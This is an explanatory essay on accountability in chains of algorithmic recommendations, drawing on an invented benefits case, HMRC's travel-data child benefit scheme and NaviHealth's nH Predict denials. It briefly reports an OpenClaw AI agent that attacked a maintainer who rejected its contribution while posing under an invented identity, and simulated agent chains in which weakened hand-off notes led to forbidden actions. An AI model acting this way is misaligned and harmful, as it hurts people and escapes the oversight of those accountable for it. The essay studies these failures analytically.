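# Accountability in chains of algorithmic recommendations: who decided, and on what basis

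## What is a chain of algorithmic recommendations, and what does accountability mean in one?

A chain of algorithmic recommendations is a sequence of systems and people in which each one passes on a suggestion about what to do, and may change it. For example, a model estimates a risk, a second program turns the estimate into a category, a third turns the category into a proposed action, and a person approves it. Often a different organisation runs each step. Such chains occur in health insurance, policing, military targeting and aviation.

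A hand-off is the point at which a recommendation passes from one system, person or organisation to another. Steps before a given step are upstream of it, and steps after it are downstream. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* that one company can be upstream in one relationship and downstream in another, and that the two terms lose their meaning in a loop.

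In an invented case, a benefits agency pays a claimant every month. A supplier's fraud model, version 3.1, gives the claimant a score of 0.62. A second firm's case platform labels every score of 0.60 or more "high risk" and removes the score. A third firm's workflow tool turns the label into "suspend payment" and sends that to two caseworkers at the agency. Only one of them has to agree, but both click "agree".

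| Step | What comes in | What goes out |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud model, version 3.1 | the claimant's record | 0.62 |
| Case platform | 0.62 | "high risk" |
| Workflow tool | "high risk" | "suspend payment" |
| Two caseworkers | "suspend payment" | "agree" (twice) |

When a single caseworker consults a single tool, she enters the record, sees a score of 0.62, and knows which product produced it and whom to call if it looks odd. She can ask how many people with that score turned out to be committing fraud, and weigh the answer against what she knows of the claimant. The decision is then hers in a fairly ordinary sense, even if the supplier shares the blame for a bad model. In the chain, the two caseworkers see only a phrase that reads like an instruction, with no number. Somebody built the score, somebody picked a cut-off for a label, somebody matched the label to an action, and the two caseworkers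 clicked, but perhaps nobody ever judged that 0.62 was a good enough reason to stop this person's money.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, describe a related idea, the algorithmic supply chain, in which several actors, linked by flows of data, contribute to the production, deployment, use and functionality of an AI technology. One of their examples is exam-proctoring software that repackages Amazon's facial recognition for sale to universities. A supply chain includes people who are never involved in an individual case, such as the workers who label training data. A chain of recommendations is narrower, consisting of the parts of the supply chain involved in a particular case, including the people who act on the recommendations.

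Two of their observations apply directly to chains of recommendations. The participants need not know of one another or have chosen to work together. The route can also change from one case to the next, so it may not be possible to draw the chain in advance. For example, a face detected in a video stream might trigger a call to a separate recognition service, whose result might trigger an alert in another system.

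### Accountability and its neighbours

People use "accountability" for almost anything good about an institution. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". Much of the recent writing on AI borrows the narrower definition from his 2007 paper, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, in which accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum is whoever the actor answers to, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist.

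Each part of the definition rules something out. A supplier that publishes documentation for its fraud model has been transparent, which helps, but no particular forum has to scrutinise the document. An agency that voluntarily issues a press release is not meeting an obligation. The part about consequences is more contested, since some scholars think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens takes the stricter view because the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely handing over information. He avoids the word "sanctions", though, because ombudsmen in many countries cannot impose any and still get people redress.

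In the benefits case, the agency may have to answer to an appeal tribunal, an auditor and a legislature, each with different concerns. A tribunal will ask whether the suspension was lawful, while an auditor may care more about whether the system saves money. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. The supplier may answer to the agency, or only to the platform firm that buys its scores, and the consequence it faces is probably a lost contract. The claimant may have no way to question the supplier.

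None of this is the same as having caused the suspension, being to blame for it, or being liable in law. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates these senses, drawing on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. It counts something as a causal contribution if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. The two caseworkers show why the simpler "but for" test is not enough. The payment would still have stopped if either caseworker had not clicked, because the other did, so on that test neither made any difference. But the score, the label rule, the workflow rule and the first caseworker's click were together sufficient to stop the payment, and without her click the other three were not. She therefore contributed, and by the same reasoning so did her colleague and everyone upstream.

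Nearly everyone in a chain therefore contributes causally to the outcome. On Porter and colleagues' account, a person is morally responsible only if they also had a practical choice and could foresee the consequences, and they deserve blame only if they also fell short of some duty or standard of care. A caseworker who never saw the score may not have been able to foresee the consequences. The same may be true of an engineer at the supplier who had no idea that a score of 0.60 would stop anyone's income. Everyone can be a cause of a bad suspension while few people, or possibly none, meet the conditions for blame. The software can't be blamed either, because on this account it cannot choose to act otherwise and so is not a moral agent.

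Legal liability has its own rules, which differ by country and branch of law. In a common-law negligence claim, the claimant needs a duty of care, a breach of it, harm that the breach caused, and harm of the kind the duty covers. One person can also be held liable when others were at fault too. When an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver carried criminal liability. She had been negligent, but Porter and colleagues note that the engineering failures were also well documented.

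By contrast, someone can be accountable without having done anything wrong. A minister, for example, answers to parliament for officials she has never met. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) observe in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that others may designate someone as accountable because of their wealth, their place in a hierarchy or their ability to give an explanation. So the benefits agency could owe the claimant a full explanation even if the supplier made every mistake. The political theorist Dennis Thompson argues in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), however, that accountability and contribution need to correspond, because people respond badly to incentives tied to outcomes they could not reasonably think they caused. Still, a temporary gap between the two is useful, because a tribunal can start asking questions before anyone has worked out who was at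 fault.

### Many hands

Thompson (1980) named the central difficulty "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, an article about government rather than software. He argued that when many officials contribute in many ways to a decision, it becomes hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. The usual answers were to hold either the person at the top or the whole group responsible, and he thought both distorted the idea of moral responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each individual contributed and whether she did so voluntarily.

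The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, restate it as a problem at several levels: no single person in a company makes all the development decisions, separate groups write separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and hardware can fail in ways that look like software faults. Nissenbaum also noticed that the most visible cause of a mishap is often separate from the decision that led to it. In the benefits case, an investigator would see the clicks first, but the choice of 0.60 as the cut-off affected the outcome more than either click did.

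Part of the difficulty in finding who is responsible comes from asking too broad a question. Thompson's example is the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, where there may be no individual who caused the environmental harm but several who skipped the usual safety precautions in drilling the well. Likewise, "who decided that the platform would pass on the label without the number?" is a better question than "who suspended the payment?" because the answer is probably a particular person. But Thompson concedes that narrower questions have limits, since the individual faults behind a disaster often add up to much less than the harm.

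Accountability is even harder when a chain crosses company boundaries. Bovens describes four ways in which a forum can cope with many hands: it can hold accountable the organisation as a whole, its head, any member on behalf of all, or each person in proportion to what he or she did. Most of these depend on there being an organisation with a clear boundary, a head and members. The benefits chain runs through four organisations and has no head. Cobbe and colleagues say that typically no single actor has overall control. A forum can still question each organisation in turn, but it gets four partial accounts, each of which may be reasonable.

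Each part of a chain can be reasonable while the whole is not. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) lists three reasons why the user at the end of a supply chain may not know of risks from further up. Suppliers may keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons; a supplier may not realise that it has created a risk; or the risk may come from the way components interact, and so appear only in use. The third is the difficult one for accountability. A score of 0.62 may be a good estimate, a cut-off of 0.60 may be sensible if "high risk" means "have a look at this one", and suspending payment may be sensible for cases near 0.95. Together, they stop the income of someone who scored 0.02 above the cut-off.

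### The accountability horizon

This is hard to notice from inside the chain because each participant can see only so far along it. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the accountability horizon, the point beyond which an actor cannot "see". Participants generally know whom they deal with directly, and perhaps whom those parties deal with in turn. Beyond that, they may neither understand the data flows nor be able to find out about them.

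In the benefits case, the caseworkers are three steps from the fraud model, with the workflow tool and the case platform in between. If each party can see only two steps along the chain, the supplier that produced the score and the caseworkers who acted on it cannot see each other. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same idea using graphs. If a component's owner knows the network only up to some number of links away, the owner cannot see interactions among components further off and will not know to watch for them.

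The estimate that an organisation can see one or two steps along the chain is a generalisation from how firms connect and contract with each other, not a measurement, and the real distance surely varies. Cen and colleagues give it indirect support. They searched more than 13,000 public documents and found relationships among about 9,700 actors in the AI industry, but they describe the links between organisations as sparsely documented, and public documents leave out private deals. In some chains an organisation may not be able to see even one step. *Position is Power* (2025) looks at system prompts, the standing instructions that organisations add to a language model before a user types anything. When several organisations in a chain add prompts, each can see only its own, so it may know who its supplier is without knowing what the supplier told the model to do.

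The horizon also makes it harder to keep the records needed later for accountability. Cobbe and colleagues explain that a firm can't know what information to keep, or in what form, if it doesn't know whom it will have to answer to. They suggest tracking data as it moves between firms and requiring AI providers to check who their customers are and what they intend to do. But a customer check may reveal only one or two more steps in the chain, and they expect no easy solution.

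Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that some arrangements make accountability impossible because nobody in them can be the one who answers for what happens. They used 20 diagnostic questions to examine OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, one instance of which had attacked a software maintainer after he rejected its contribution. They found 17 of the 20 conditions they checked for. The agent operated under an invented human identity and no one could identify its operator, so there does seem to be nobody to hold accountable. But this is one system, chosen partly because of the incident, so the count is weak evidence of how common such arrangements are. In the benefits chain, by contrast, the agency exists in law, has an address and can appear before a tribunal, though it may not be able to give an adequate answer there.

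### Three gaps

One reason is that ownership of the decision is split. A decision owner is a person or body with the authority to make a decision, the information to make it well and the duty to answer for it. Here the caseworkers have the authority, the supplier knows most about the score, and the duty to answer probably falls on the agency.

Incomplete traceability is a separate failure that can occur even where ownership is clear. Traceability is the ability to follow a decision back through every hand-off to its sources. For example, someone who starts from "suspend payment" can trace it back to "high risk", but then needs another firm's records to learn that "high risk" came from a number, what the number was, and which version of which model produced it.

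Escalation can also fail. To escalate is to pass a doubt to someone with the authority to stop or change the decision. If the supplier discovers that version 3.1 scores some claimants too high, it can tell the platform firm, but that firm may not know that its label stops payments. If one of the caseworkers had declined to click, the other's click would have suspended the payment anyway, because agreement by either was enough. Her doubt would not have reached anyone who could stop the suspension.

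## What happens to a recommendation as it passes from one system to the next?

In the benefits case, the rule that turned 0.62 into "high risk" gives the same label to 0.60 and 0.97, so a borderline case and a clear one look the same further down the chain. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in AI agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps. An agent passes on the same output whether it barely preferred an option or was sure of it. The paper calls this "confidence laundering", because a shaky judgement in a tidy format looks as if someone had checked it.

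Cutting scores into bands also hides some changes and exaggerates others. A rise from 0.62 to 0.95 leaves the label alone, while a fall from 0.62 to 0.58 removes it. Passing on the score with the label would help. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, every downstream model they tested was less overconfident when it received some indication of the upstream model's uncertainty. But they also point out that a single number doesn't show why the model is uncertain. A score of 0.62 might mean that the claimant's record is ambiguous or that half of it is missing, and a caseworker ought to reread the file in the first case and phone the claimant in the second. They propose passing on part of the model's internal state, which another program might be able to use but a caseworker could not.

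Suppose the platform instead ranked claimants and showed the caseworkers the top fifty each month. A rank depends on everyone else's scores, so a claimant who scored 0.62 might come 30th in a quiet month and 200th in a busy one. The caseworkers would not know whether the 51st case was any different from the 50th. The supplier would not find out how many low scorers were committing fraud, because nobody would investigate them.

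AI agents often simply cut a long text until it fits. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes software that shortens a tool's output before the language model reads it and drops older parts of the conversation as the work goes on. The loss is systematic because it depends on the cutting rule and how the data is arranged. If the rule keeps only the beginning of each claimant's file, whatever the agency files last goes missing every time.

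Merging several outputs into one hides how much they differ. If the platform firm bought a second fraud score and averaged the two, scores of 0.95 and 0.29 would come out as 0.62, and so would two scores of 0.62. Yet a gap as wide as the first is a good reason for someone to review the file. Labelling a claimant "high risk" whenever either model flags them would wrongly label more honest claimants. Two models that each wrongly flag 5% of honest claimants would together flag nearly 10%, if their mistakes were unrelated.

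### The supplier updates its model

The next month, the supplier replaces version 3.1 of the fraud model with version 3.2. The claimant's record has not changed, but the new version gives it a score of 0.58, so the "high risk" label disappears. If the workflow tool has a rule for that label but none for its absence, the payment stays suspended because of a label that the platform would no longer give.

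To recognise this as a side effect of the update, somebody would have to know that the record had not changed, that the model had, and that the two scores fell on either side of 0.60. Perhaps nobody in the chain knows all three.

| Participant | Record unchanged? | Model changed? | Score crossed 0.60? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | knows, if it keeps old records | knows | does not know the cut-off |
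| Platform firm | does not know | knows only if the supplier sends the version number | knows, if it keeps old scores |
| Workflow firm | does not know | does not know | sees only that the label has gone |
| Caseworkers | can find out from the file | do not know | do not know |
| Claimant | knows | does not know | does not know |

The supplier could have caught the problem in advance by running both versions on a batch of old records, but an engineer who doesn't know that anyone uses 0.60 as a cutoff would probably think a drop of 0.04 harmless. The platform firm could have caught it afterwards, although without a version number it would be natural to assume that the claimant's circumstances had changed. The caseworkers are badly placed to notice the problem because they just don't receive a task.

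Version 3.2 may well produce better fraud scores than version 3.1, but whoever set the platform's threshold for suspected fraud at 0.60 chose it for version 3.1. If version 3.2 scores everybody 0.04 lower, the platform will drop the label for every claimant who used to score between 0.60 and 0.64. The agency's monthly figures will then show a fall in suspected fraud, even if claimants' behaviour has not changed.

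### Summaries written by language models

Many chains now pass on text, which a language model has often shortened or reworded. The case platform might send the workflow tool a sentence such as "payment history may suggest undeclared income". The word "may" is important, and rewording can easily remove it.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, gave five language models single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and asked them to paraphrase each sentence or rewrite it for newspaper readers or patients. Another model judged which sentence in each pair sounded more certain. Depending on the model and the task, 12.5% to 75.3% of the rewrites differed from the original in certainty, and most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one case, a radiologist had listed lung disease as one possible explanation for what the X-ray showed,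 and the paraphrase gave it as the cause.

Each model also rewrote its own output several times. On the radiology sentences, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% after one rewrite and 40% after five. On the scientific sentences, most of the change came with the first rewrite. Telling the models to preserve certainty, along with two other instructions, roughly balanced the increases and decreases, but around 40% of the rewrites still changed the certainty. The measure is imprecise because human annotators agreed only weakly with each other about which sentence was more certain, though the judging model matched their consensus better than the average annotator did. The rates were much lower when the models worked on whole documents, at 2% to 5% of the sentences in radiology reports.

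*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that summaries of Japanese YouTube videos tended to lose conversational hedges rather than formal ones. If the same holds in a benefits office, a summary of a note from a phone call is more likely to drop "I think she said March" than "date unconfirmed".

A caveat can also survive the hand-off but lose its effect. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, built simulated office tasks in which an AI reviewer correctly found a reason to stop, such as a missing security approval for sending a document outside the company. A second step wrote a hand-off note, and a third chose an action with access to the note but not the full policy. When the note kept the reason unchanged, the third step never chose a forbidden action. When the note left the missing approval for someone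 to sort out later, the reason lost its force in 76.7% of cases, and a forbidden action followed in 60.8%. Repeated summarising weakened 97.2% of the notes and led to a forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. One note still mentioned the approval but called it a formality.

Sun and colleagues designed each condition to push the note in a particular direction, so these percentages measure the effect of such notes and give little indication of how often agents write them unprompted. They also set up the third step so that caveats would not stop it from acting.

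Their repairs may be more useful. In one comparison, the third step chose a forbidden action 81.2% of the time without repairs. Restoring a description of the missing approval lowered this only to 73.4%, but restoring the "stop" label lowered it to zero. If the benefits chain behaves similarly, a supplier that wants its doubts to affect later steps should send "do not suspend on this score alone" as well as an explanation of the doubt.

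Facts can change too. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small open models translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news story began with a lorry driver who paid a fine after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car. After 100 rounds through Thai, a small car received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion. With one of the models, accuracy on news stories fell about four and a half times as fast through Thai as through French. Tighter instructions and less randomness in the model's choice of words slowed the damage. The models are old, and no benefits agency passes information along this way. When Belem and colleagues tested certainty, removing the randomness made the distortion worse. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so they suggest only that a setting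 that protects facts may not protect hedges.

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested newer models on knowledge they had to work out for themselves. He wrote 56 small text games with hidden rules and compared a single agent that played eight rounds of a game, keeping its whole history, with a chain of eight agents that played one round each and left the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models did worse in the chain. Between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from experience was lost, and for four of the models the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent did in its fourth round.

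Liu's design usefully separates the causes of loss. A new agent that received the complete record of earlier rounds did about as well as the agent that had played them, so changing the agent caused no measurable loss. Compressing the record to 300 characters did cause a loss. For the two strongest models, the largest loss came from writing each note from the previous one. When the writer could consult the full record but still had only 300 characters, those models recovered 70% and 82% of the loss on the ten games where each had lost most. A weaker model recovered 40%. Liu does not expect the size of the loss to carry over to real work, but it is plausible that in other chains, too, a summary of a summary is worse than a fresh summary of the same length.

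A summary may also leave out different things depending on whom it is about. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* explains that Rickman took 617 real long-term-care records, changed only the pronouns and other gendered words, and gave both versions to the same language model. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* reports that Google's Gemma underplayed women's physical and mental health needs, writing "she requires assistance" where it would write "he is disabled" about a man. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. A care planner who reads one summary cannot tell which model's tendencies shaped it.

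### Hidden instructions

In *Position is Power*, Anna Neumann and three colleagues tested how much it matters whether information appears in the system prompt, which the user can't see, or in the user's own message. They told six commercial models who the user was, for example a Christian or a union leader, in one place or the other. Each model described 50 demographic groups to a user from each of those groups, and a separate program scored how negative each description was.

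For each group, the study measured the gap between the most and least negative descriptions across users, then averaged the gaps. In five of the six models, the average gap was wider when the information was in the system prompt. The increase was largest in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.335 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible gap, while GPT-4o mini showed almost no change (-0.003).

The same models also ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as an organ transplant list. Although the user's race had no bearing on the cases, Gemini 1.5 Pro put case C above case B when told in the system prompt that the user was Black, but B above C when told in the user's message.

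The study is limited evidence about chains. It varied one hidden prompt at a time and did not combine prompts from several organisations, so it cannot show whether the effects build up. The two conditions also differed in wording as well as position. The system prompt told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", whereas the user's message said only "I am" and the description. That extra instruction probably explains some of the gap. The models date from 2024. Still, the study shows that wording the user cannot see can reorder a priority list.

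### Edits, reuse and old data

People change recommendations as well, and not always for the worse. Belem and colleagues ran their certainty measure on journalists' news stories about the same scientific findings and found that certainty had shifted in 23.9% of them, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% of the models' news versions. They warn that the comparison is not controlled, since the journalists had other aims and more context. In the benefits case, a caseworker might change "suspend payment" to "suspend payment unless documents arrive by Friday" because she knows the claimant has been in hospital. If the system stores only the final text, the next reader can't tell that the added condition came from the caseworker's knowledge of the claimant rather than from a rule.

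Child benefit in Britain provides a real example of reuse and ageing. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays the benefit, and claimants must normally live in the UK. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, describes how HMRC tried to find claimants who had moved abroad. The Home Office matched claimants against airline data and gave HMRC the names of those who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. HMRC then opened an enquiry, stopped the payment at once and wrote to the family for proof of residence.

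Airline data record an intention to travel, but HMRC was using them to decide where people lived. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that one family who lost their payments had never flown, because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. People in Northern Ireland who flew out from there and came home through Dublin or another Irish airport, crossing the land border, also looked as if they had never returned.

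HMRC had tested the method in 2024 on the previous 12 months of travel. For the wider rollout from August 2025, the Home Office checked the previous five years. A missing return flight from 2021 is poor evidence of where a family lives in 2025. The reason for the exercise was that benefit records also go out of date. Most fraud and error in child benefit arises because claimants have not told HMRC about a change in their circumstances.

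The National Audit Office estimated that 38% of the matches HMRC investigated in the rollout were confirmed cases of ineligibility, compared with 54% in the pilot. HMRC attributes the difference to letting people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. The longer look-back is another likely cause, but the figures don't show how much each contributed. According to The Detail, around 13,700 of about 23,800 families wrongly lost their payments.

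### Effects that a test of one part misses

A test of the airline data alone would not have shown how HMRC would use them. Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that AI evaluations have a similar gap. Some test a language model without the prompts, filters and databases that other companies add. Others test the finished product as a black box, and may detect a failure without finding its cause. Neumann and Singh call the combined effect of the parts on one another a "cascade", and want auditors to examine it directly.

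In one example, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the combined text as a crisis. A language model then writes a response to a crisis, and the company receives a formal report, though the employee may only have had a bad afternoon.

The example is invented and the paper contains no experiment, but Sun and colleagues provide some evidence for the argument. In one of their comparisons, light summarising weakened the reason to stop in 25% of the notes, but no forbidden action followed, so a test of the final action alone would have passed all of these notes. Heavier summarising led to forbidden actions in more than half of cases.

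### When a later step puts an earlier error right

Although information can be lost at a hand-off, staff can also use it to catch mistakes. In HMRC's pilot, before contacting anyone, experienced staff checked the payroll system for signs that the claimant had kept working in the UK. This removed 12% of the matches. The check worked because payroll records come from employers, so a claimant who missed a flight would still appear in them.

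The independence of the checks matters more than their number. Suppose the fraud model wrongly flags 10 in every 100 honest claimants, and a second check has the same error rate. If their mistakes are unrelated, about one honest claimant in 100 will be flagged by both. If the second check relies on the same faulty records, all ten may be.

HMRC dropped the upfront payroll check for the rollout. In a written answer to the UK Parliament (2025), the government said this was to streamline the process. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had to use temporary staff and judged the check too complicated for them, so it moved the check to the end of the enquiry. By then the payments had stopped. After complaints, HMRC brought back a simplified version, and by mid-November around 40% of eligible claimants had their payments restored automatically. They made up roughly 5,500 families, or nearly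 a quarter of all the enquiries, which suggests that there were even more cases for the check to catch in the rollout than in the pilot.

A payroll record can clear a claimant flagged as non-resident, but the lack of one proves little, since a parent without a job won't have one. Whoever checks the recommendation later also needs to know what it was based on. A caseworker who sees "non-resident since March, from airline data" can look for a payslip from April, but one who sees only "suspend payment" doesn't know which fact to check.

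Systems often repeat a mistake in the record even when they have fresh evidence that could expose it. Each agent in Liu's chains played a round before writing its note, so it could have caught its predecessor's errors. Yet in the two strongest models, the next note corrected a false statement 16% and 20% of the time, and repeated it 60% and 49% of the time. Catching an error at one step may also leave it in the record. When Sun and colleagues told the final step to check for permission before acting, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the notes were still defective, so the next system to read one would have to catch the problem again.

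## Why does no one own the final decision?

A caseworker who notices a mistake can correct it only if the decision is hers to change. Owning a decision in that sense requires formal authority, practical control and knowledge. Formal authority is the right to make the decision under a law, contract or job description. Practical control is the ability to change what happens. Knowledge includes the facts of the case and the basis for the recommendation. A family doctor who examines a patient and writes a prescription has all three.

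A chain tends to divide formal authority, knowledge and practical control among different people. In the benefits case, the caseworkers have the authority and the supplier has most of the knowledge, but whoever set the cut-off at 0.60 has much of the practical control, because the cut-off determines which claimants the caseworkers hear about. The people with formal authority usually have to answer for the decision, perhaps because authority is the easiest of the three to look up.

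### The 17th day

In June 2019, Frances Walter, an 85-year-old from Wisconsin, was in a nursing home with a shattered shoulder. She had a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private company provides the benefits of Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired NaviHealth to manage nursing-home care, and NaviHealth used a program called nH Predict. Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported what happened next for STAT, a health news outlet, in a series reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

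The program compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of 6 million earlier patients in a database. It produces a six-page report with an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date. For Walter, the estimate was 16.6 days. NaviHealth's assessments of whether she still qualified for coverage repeatedly referred to the program's predictions. Two days before the denial, one of the company's medical directors cited the 16.6 days in stating that she had recovered enough to no longer meet Medicare's criteria. On the 17th day, Security Health Plan stopped paying, having concluded that she could go back to the apartment where she lived alone.

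According to Walter's medical notes, her pain was at the top of the scale, and she could not dress, use the toilet or push a walking frame without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment. By then she had spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes.

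*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a NaviHealth document that is presumably hers. The document gives the same estimate for an unnamed patient who entered a nursing home on 3 June 2019 and whose lawyer said the denial came on the 17th day.

The number gained authority at each hand-off. It began as a forecast based on other people's stays, then became part of Walter's file, then one of a doctor's stated reasons. By the time the insurer acted, it had a medical opinion that cited the number.

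NaviHealth has since changed hands, and UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, has owned it since 2020. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing, explains how NaviHealth divides the work. About 1,500 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, review patients who are already in nursing homes. A coordinator may approve more days but may not refuse them. If she can't establish that the care is medically necessary, she refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are licensed doctors, and only they can deny coverage. Assuming that the procedure was much the same in 2019, ownership of a decision like the one about Walter looks roughly like this:

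| Participant | Formal authority | Practical control | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of nH Predict | none over any patient | choose how the program estimates a stay | know the model but not the patient |
| Care coordinator | can approve days, can't refuse them | decides when to review a case and whether to refer it | sees the patient's file and the estimate |
| Medical director | rules on medical need | can disregard the estimate | sees the file, but may not know how the program works |
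| Insurer | answers to Medicare for the decision | can pay anyway | depends on what the contractor passes on |
| Nursing home | none over coverage | can keep the patient and risk not being paid | knows her condition best |

Under Medicare rules, the nursing home also has to give the patient the notice that her coverage is ending. She receives a detailed explanation only if she appeals. Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represents Medicare patients in Wisconsin, told Ross and Herman that she often finds the nH Predict report only after filing a legal complaint. NaviHealth replied that it routinely shares the program's findings with doctors and patients, if not the report itself.

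People can also lose track of how a tool is used over time. Tom Scully, who founded NaviHealth and sold it in 2015, said the tool as he knew it was valuable, but he had "no idea what United's doing" with it. People may also overestimate what a tool offers. Before the strike on the Iranian city of Minab, staff expected more of one tool than its contract covered.

### How a forecast becomes a deadline

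Under the procedure that UnitedHealth Group describes, coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review each patient's need for care. The tool never denies coverage itself, and the company stresses that coordinators have the final say on the schedule. But patients can lose coverage at a review, and an early estimated discharge date is likely to bring the review forward.

Coordinators may also have had less freedom than the procedure implies. According to *Denied by AI*, the Online Journalism Awards' summary of STAT's series, NaviHealth set an overall target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the program projected, and pressed staff to follow the projections almost exactly or face dismissal. For Walter's estimate of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to a whole caseload, a hundred patients with the same estimate would have had about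 17 days of leeway between them, and one patient who stayed an extra fortnight would have used most of it.

A target like that shifts practical control from the coordinator to whoever set it, even though her job description stays the same. The evidence for the target comes from NaviHealth employees and confidential documents that STAT obtained, and no court has yet tested it.

A second case from the series was similar. Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor told her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance arm, used an algorithm that predicted a stay of 15 days, and she received notice that payment had ended a couple of days after the predicted date. Her daughter made about a hundred phone calls to find out why. Millam lost two appeals and ran up a bill of almost $40,000 before a judge ruled that the insurer should pay in full.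 Reporters looking for wrongful denials will find cases like these, so the cases show what can happen but are weak evidence of how often it does.

The figures from the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations cover far more patients but are harder to interpret. They concern prior authorization, in which the insurer must approve care before it begins. UnitedHealthcare refused 1.4% of requests for nursing-home care in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which NaviHealth handled them. Over the same period, its refusal rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%. But the company was bringing in other automated tools at the time, and insurers told the subcommittee that only doctors could issue final denials on medical grounds. The figures don't distinguish the effect of nH Predict from that of a change in policy.

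Another of the tools shows how control can shift while formal authority stays the same. In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a model that approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to human reviewers. Reviews became faster and the denial rate rose, although people still made every denial. According to the minutes of an internal committee, the rate rose because of evidence against the requests that the original reviewers had missed. If that is true, the tool improved the decisions. Either way, reviewers with the same formal powers reached different results because of software that someone else had chosen.

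### Who decided, according to each side

Families of patients sued UnitedHealth and NaviHealth in Minnesota in 2023, in a proposed class action named after the estate of Gene Lokken. They allege that a program called nH Predict replaced doctors in denying coverage. Mealey's *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (2026), a legal news report, repeats their allegation that the company knew the model "has a 90% error rate". The complaint derives that figure from how often patients win appeals. The figure doesn't show how often the program is wrong, because patients appealed fewer than a tenth of all prior authorization denials by Medicare Advantage insurers in 2022 and probably chose strong cases.

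UnitedHealth Group says that NaviHealth does not use nH Predict to deny care, and that medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient individually. In its brief, the company adds that the directors have never relied on the program to deny prior authorization, citing a sworn declaration by Allysia Druga, a vice-president at NaviHealth. The cited paragraph doesn't contain that statement. Druga says there that the company does not currently use the program for prior authorization. She also says that from 2019 until May 2023, reviewers ran an nH Predict report when they referred a request to a medical director. These were the cases in which a doctor might refuse, so it matters how the doctors used the reports.

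The company's documents are also inconsistent. Notes in a January 2022 presentation describe a coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement for a patient still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the notes are mistaken if they suggest the program decided on admissions.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the patients' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the contract claims proceed because UnitedHealthcare's policy documents promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" will make the decisions. The court therefore has to establish who decided, and will not rule on whether the patients needed more care. This is one of the few lawsuits in which the central issue is who owned a decision.

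The two sides then argued over which documents UnitedHealth had to disclose. UnitedHealth objected to handing over the measures it uses to judge coordinators' performance, arguing only from formal authority that coordinators can't deny coverage. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, rejected that argument and required documents on how the company evaluates, pays and disciplines coordinators. UnitedHealth must also disclose who developed nH Predict, what they hoped to gain from it, whether they designed it to replace doctors' judgement, and what the company's AI Review Board thought of it. It may withhold the program's source code, data, rules and medical guidelines. The patients may therefore learn the purpose of the estimates but not how the program produces them.

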